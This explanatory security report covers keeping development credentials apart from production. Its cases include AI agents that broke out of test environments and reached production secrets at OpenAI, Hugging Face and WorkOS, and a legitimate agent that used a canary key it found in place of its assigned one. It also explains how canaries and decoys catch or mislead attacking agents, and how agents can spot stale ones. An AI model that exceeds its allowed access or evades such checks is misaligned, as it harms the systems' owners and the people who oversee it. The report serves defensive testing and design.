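OpenAI's main lesson is that a company needs several independent controls, because an agent may find a flaw in any one of them. It also warns that assessing each weakness separately may not reveal attack paths. Risky code must now run in its own virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network restrictions. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, so that another program like Artifactory can't be used to bypass those restrictions. It plans to run regular automated attacks on its own systems and to plant tripwires, which work like canary credentials.

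These changes would make it harder to repeat the Artifactory route. But the published plan concentrates on networks, isolation and monitoring, and doesn't describe any change to how OpenAI divides its stored secrets. An intruder who gets past the new barriers could therefore still find hundreds of secrets in one place.

Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. It also stopped programs in its clusters from querying the cloud service that had supplied the servers' credentials. Delinea considers this the most effective single way to stop the attack, and it required only a change of settings.

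### The time each design gained

A partial path to production is meant to slow an intruder down and give the owner a warning. How much time the owner gained varied widely between cases.

| Case | From | To | Time | Warning along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the clean-up | First note on the message board | Administrator access to Artifactory | 45 days | Staff saw message-board activity in late May |
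| OpenAI, after the clean-up | Rebuilt Artifactory online | Administrator access again | 7 days | OpenAI mentions none |
| Hugging Face | Discovery of the 14 user tokens | Full control of two clusters | 37 hours | Monitoring linked the signals but didn't escalate them |
| LastPass | End of the development breach | Start of the activity against the backups | Less than a day | LastPass had detected the development breach |
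| Barracuda | One unused cloud key | About ten cloud accounts | 44 hours | Somebody noticed at the end |

In three cases, the extra steps gave the owner a warning before the worst happened, but the owners mostly failed to act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue, and Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack but didn't alert anyone urgently enough. On 19 July, an alert arrived at 12:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

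Both companies have since promised to react faster. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It already knew what to look for when it reached that conclusion, so a new kind of attack might take longer to spot. Hugging Face now aims to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

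A fast response helps only if there is time between the attacker's steps. A response within thirty minutes would have been fast enough to interrupt the 37 hours at Hugging Face, but nobody could have acted in the one second between the first cluster and the next, because the shared connector credential had reduced what should have been several steps to one.

Agents also do more in the available time than people do. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,613 actions in total, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds that day. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's view that this speed makes ordinary weaknesses a bigger problem for defenders, because agents test more paths and replace failed ones sooner.

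If the bookshop's staff read alerts only on weekdays, an intruder who starts at six on Friday evening has 63 hours before anyone arrives at nine on Monday morning. That is longer than the agents needed at Hugging Face or the intruder needed in the Barracuda case. The bookshop would need either someone on call at weekends or a system that disables a credential when it is used in an unexpected way.

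## Testing with a deliberate leak and responding to a real one

The bookshop's table of what each credential opens lists only the access people remembered to add, so the team checks it with a leak exercise. They give an authorised tester exactly the credentials in one agent's workspace, set a time limit, and record how far the tester gets.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar exercise. AI agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a copy of the institute's research platform and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in model fees. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

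AISI also had a coding agent look for flaws just by reading the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. The method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. There is much less doubt about whether a flaw is serious when a tester has actually used it to reach the data.

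### Running the exercise

For the bookshop, one round would go like this:

1. An engineer copies everything the agent can read in one workspace, including environment variables and tool settings. Choosing only the credentials that seem relevant would leave out the forgotten ones.
2. The tester gets these credentials and four hours, and works from a different machine, as a thief would.
3. The tester records every asset and further credential obtained, with the time and the step that led to it.
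4. The team repairs the design, starting with the step that opened the most.
5. The tester starts again with the same kinds of credentials and the same time limit. When a round ends cleanly, the team moves on to another workspace.

The tester can be a person or an AI agent, which is cheap enough to run after every repair. In one of AISI's methods, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran, which would be a sensible choice for a first exercise.

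The tester needs firm limits, because the ARTEX agent that broke into WorkOS was supposed to be running in an isolated test. The bookshop should name the permitted systems and hours in writing and run the exercise on a staging copy filled with invented customers. The copy needs its own credentials, with the same permissions as the real ones, so that nobody can use a key leaked during the exercise to get into the real systems. Network rules that the tester can't change should block connections to every system not on the permitted list, including those of outside companies such as the payment service. Someone who can stop the test must watch it, and the log must be kept where the tester can't reach it. Afterwards, the team should cancel every credential it issued and delete any account the tester created.

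Even if testing on the copy finds no problems, an engineer should also try the development credentials by hand on the real production systems, because the copy can differ from them. If any credential works, the engineer should go no further than signing in.

### Criteria that somebody can check

Before the test starts, the team should agree on what counts as a pass. If the test runs in a staging copy, "production" means the copy's versions of the live systems.

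| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tester read no production data | The database's access log |
| The tester changed nothing in production | A comparison of code, settings and records before and after |
| The tester obtained no stronger credential | The tester's list, checked against the inventory |
| An alert arrived and somebody or something revoked the credential within five minutes of its first use | The times in the alert and the issuer's log |

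A stronger credential is one that allows an action none of the starting credentials allowed. Obtaining one counts as a failure even if the tester never uses it, because a real intruder could keep it for later. The five-minute limit comes from the fastest theft in Microsoft's ARTEX report, and a team that relies on people to answer alerts will probably miss that limit.

If the system cancels the tester's key after three minutes, nobody learns what the key would have opened in four hours. The bookshop should therefore run some rounds with automatic revocation off, to test the design, and others with it on, to test the response.

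### An invented exercise before and after repair

Suppose the agent's workspace contains the test key, a token for pushing code to one branch, and the model key. The bookshop runs an automated tester three times. Each time, the tester finds the deployment password in the test database, because somebody restored an old backup that contained it. In two of the runs, it also pushes a test that prints the build pipeline's environment variables, including a password for the live order database, and uses that password to read customer records.

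The team removes the deployment password from the database and the backup, and issues a new password. It stops giving secrets to tests that nobody has approved. It also sets up an alert and automatic revocation for the test key, both triggered when the key is used from an unfamiliar machine. Then it runs the tester five more times with automatic revocation off and five with it on.

| Criterion | Before repair | After repair |
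|---|---|---|
| No production data read | Failed in 2 of 3 runs | Passed in all runs |
| No production change | Passed in all runs | Passed in all runs |
| No stronger credential | Failed in all runs | Passed in all runs |
| Alert and revocation within five minutes | Failed, with an alert after 3 hours and revocation after 16 | Passed, with revocation after at most 3 minutes |

Five clean runs, like the 16 checks of Corvic's vault, are weak evidence that a design is safe. They are consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 45%, because at that rate five clean runs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the team would need 299 clean runs, which would cost about £45,000 at £150 each.

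Even 299 clean runs would only cover that tester and that version of the system. A better model might succeed, and AISI expects that spending more on its own models would have turned up further flaws. A single successful run, however, proves that a path exists.

A tester can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defences. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set small AI models against a mock records service. In one trial, the models sent all 90 of their export requests to an address that didn't exist, so the lack of stolen records was little evidence that the defences worked. The bookshop is less likely to mistake a tester's failure for a successful repair, because the same tester got in before the repair. If it changes testers, it should first check that the new one can break into the unrepaired copy.

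### Checks that run between exercises

An engineer can undo a repair the next day by giving the test key one extra permission. An automated check can catch this by reading the permission settings before each change takes effect. It should also run every night to catch changes people make by hand.

Let G be all the pairs of an identity and a permission that the settings allow, directly or through a group or role. Let D be the development identities, P the production permissions, and E the approved exceptions that haven't expired. The check passes only if

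G ∩ (D × P) ⊆ E,

meaning that every production permission held by a development identity has a current exception. If an engineer adds the test program to a group that can read live orders, the check fails, names the new pair and blocks the change. A second check can compare the fingerprints of secrets in the two environments and fail if any of them match.

GitGuardian classifies 1% of the policy breaches it detects as secrets that cross environments, compared with 60% for secrets that last too long. A check for cross-environment secrets should therefore raise few alarms, making it easier for a team to insist on fixing each one.

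Some crossings from development into live systems are deliberate, such as letting a test program read the live error log while engineers look for a fault. Each exception needs a reason, a named owner and an expiry date, perhaps seven days away. On that date the system should remove both the exception and the permission it granted, and the owner must ask again if the work isn't finished. If the owner leaves the company, the exception should end that day. The agent must not be able to edit the list of exceptions.

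Like the permission maps used for the inventory, this check reads only settings, so the bookshop still needs the leak exercise to find passwords saved in the wrong place.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential has no legitimate use and is planted to raise an alert when anyone tries it. The bookshop could put one in the agent's settings file, another in the folder for Amazon keys and a third in the secret store. Each place needs a different canary so that the alert shows which place somebody has read. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, puts a unique one in each run of a build pipeline, so an alert identifies the repository and the run.

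An alert also gives the time of the request and the address it came from. It doesn't reveal who made the request or what else they took, so the team should revoke every real credential stored in the same place. If no alert comes, an intruder may still have copied the real keys and ignored the canary.

In Ghifiardi's first test, the service had a debugging page that leaked a real key, as well as decoys elsewhere. The agent never touched the decoys. It took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

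Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions for each. The agent's task description included the location of the debugging page.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

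Removing the leak did all the prevention, and the canary added a way to detect and block the agent. The model was tiny by current standards, at 4 billion parameters, and Ghifiardi calculates that 20 failures out of 20 still allow a success rate of up to 16.1%. (This uses a slightly different formula from the one above.)

Tests with stronger models come from companies that sell decoys. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports 951 attacks by ten models on a test account in Amazon's cloud. In the runs where the models gained administrator rights, they took 14 minutes on average. A canary gave a warning first in 95.9% of those runs, typically 8 minutes before the first critical action. That is enough time for an automatic system to cancel a key, but not for a person who first has to get to a computer.

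A later Tracebit study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), measured how often attacking agents succeed when nobody responds. With only ordinary canaries in place, agents reached at least one objective, such as protected data or higher privileges, in 70 of 71 runs, and within five minutes in 41 of them. Tracebit then added traps meant to mislead the agents, including a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. With all the traps in place, agents succeeded in 13 of 70 runs. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of its 10, and Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive.

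Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a paper from the security company Horizon3.ai based on work by Prinos, Brush and Denton, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers and concluded that deception still works on AI. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Microsoft found that decoys reduced ARTEX's attack traffic and detected it accurately. Help Net Security reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, such tools interact with almost everything they find, which makes them likely to touch a canary.

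That may change, since *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attack agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them. Tracebit warns that AI intruders can spot a canary that doesn't match its surroundings or appears unused for six months. Someone therefore has to keep the canaries up to date. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* describes years of doubts about that upkeep and argues that decoys may remain optional for most companies.

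A canary can also catch the company's own agent. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the canary, used it instead and lost its access. The bookshop would still find this useful to know, because an agent that tries a credential it finds might try a real one next time. But the first response should be easy to undo. Ghifiardi's service blocked only the offending client, for 15 minutes.

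### Responding to a real leak

When somebody finds the bookshop's test key in a public repository, deleting the file doesn't cancel the key. The service that issued it isn't notified of the deletion and will keep accepting the key. The file also survives in earlier commits and in any existing copies. Rewriting the repository's history would remove the old commits there but not those copies.

The response should go in this order:

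1. Revoke the credential with its issuer and end any sessions that somebody started with it. For a development key, the team can do this at once, since the worst result is a broken test server. For a production credential, somebody must know which programs depend on it, or cancelling it may take the shop offline. The inventory should list those programs in advance.
2. Find everything the credential opened, by following it through the inventory and checking the access logs for what the holder actually used.
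3. Replace every further credential that the holder could have read, and test that the old ones fail. The test key could read the deployment password, so the team replaces both.
4. Look for access that somebody created in the meantime. GitGuardian's article for Help Net Security lists new keys, accounts and role assignments as the usual places to check.

@IT describes an ARTEX intrusion in which the attackers added a new credential to an application and then gave the application the highest administrator role. If that access remains, the intruder can also read the replacement secrets. The team should remove any suspicious access as soon as it appears and check again after replacing the secrets.

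### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Many owners never get as far as the first step. GitGuardian publishes the share of leaked secrets that still work, by the year in which it found them:

| Year found | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If owners don't cancel a leaked secret soon, they seem unlikely to cancel it later. About a quarter of the secrets found in 2025 no longer work, and the share is only 13 percentage points higher for those found in 2022, which owners have had three more years to cancel. A year earlier, GitGuardian had found nearly 70% of the 2022 group still working, so roughly one in twelve of those working secrets stopped working during the year. At that rate, half of the secrets that are still valid would take about eight more years to stop working.

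GitGuardian blames the delay in replacing leaked secrets on teams' fear of causing an outage. If that is right, a list of the programs that use each credential would help more than another warning about the leak.

### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, replaced thousands of credentials after a leak but missed four. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, which handled sign-ins for Cloudflare's staff, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare's prompt response had contained the problem.

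Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare left one token and three service accounts unchanged because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. A service account is an account for a program rather than a person.

| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and bug reports |
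| Service account for Smartsheet, an outside application | Administrator rights over the bug reports |
| Source code service account | The store of source code |
| Amazon cloud service account | A separate environment for Cloudflare's app marketplace |

Believing that a credential is unused is a good reason to cancel it. Nothing breaks if the belief is right, and otherwise the program that fails shows who was using it. Cloudflare had nearly four weeks to cancel these four credentials before the intruder began trying them on 14 November.

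The next day, the intruder used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to enter the wiki and bug reports. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they would still have access if Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read reports about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. On 22 November they installed a remote-control program on the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server.

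Cloudflare received its first alert at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. Staff disabled that account 35 minutes later and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after staff had disabled the Smartsheet account. Staff removed the remote-control program just over an hour later.

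Keeping systems separate limited what the intruder could reach. The intruder could use the Amazon account, but its environment had no connection to Cloudflare's global network and held no customer data. The intruder also tried the staff sign-in system, the customer dashboard and a server in a new data centre in São Paulo, but could not get into any of them. Prince and colleagues report that no customer data or systems were affected. This information comes from Cloudflare itself, though CrowdStrike investigated separately and found nothing that the company had missed.

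The stolen documents described how Cloudflare ran its network, so as a precaution the company replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, physically separated its test and staging systems, and examined 4,893 machines for signs of the intruder. Much of its technical staff worked on this until 5 January.
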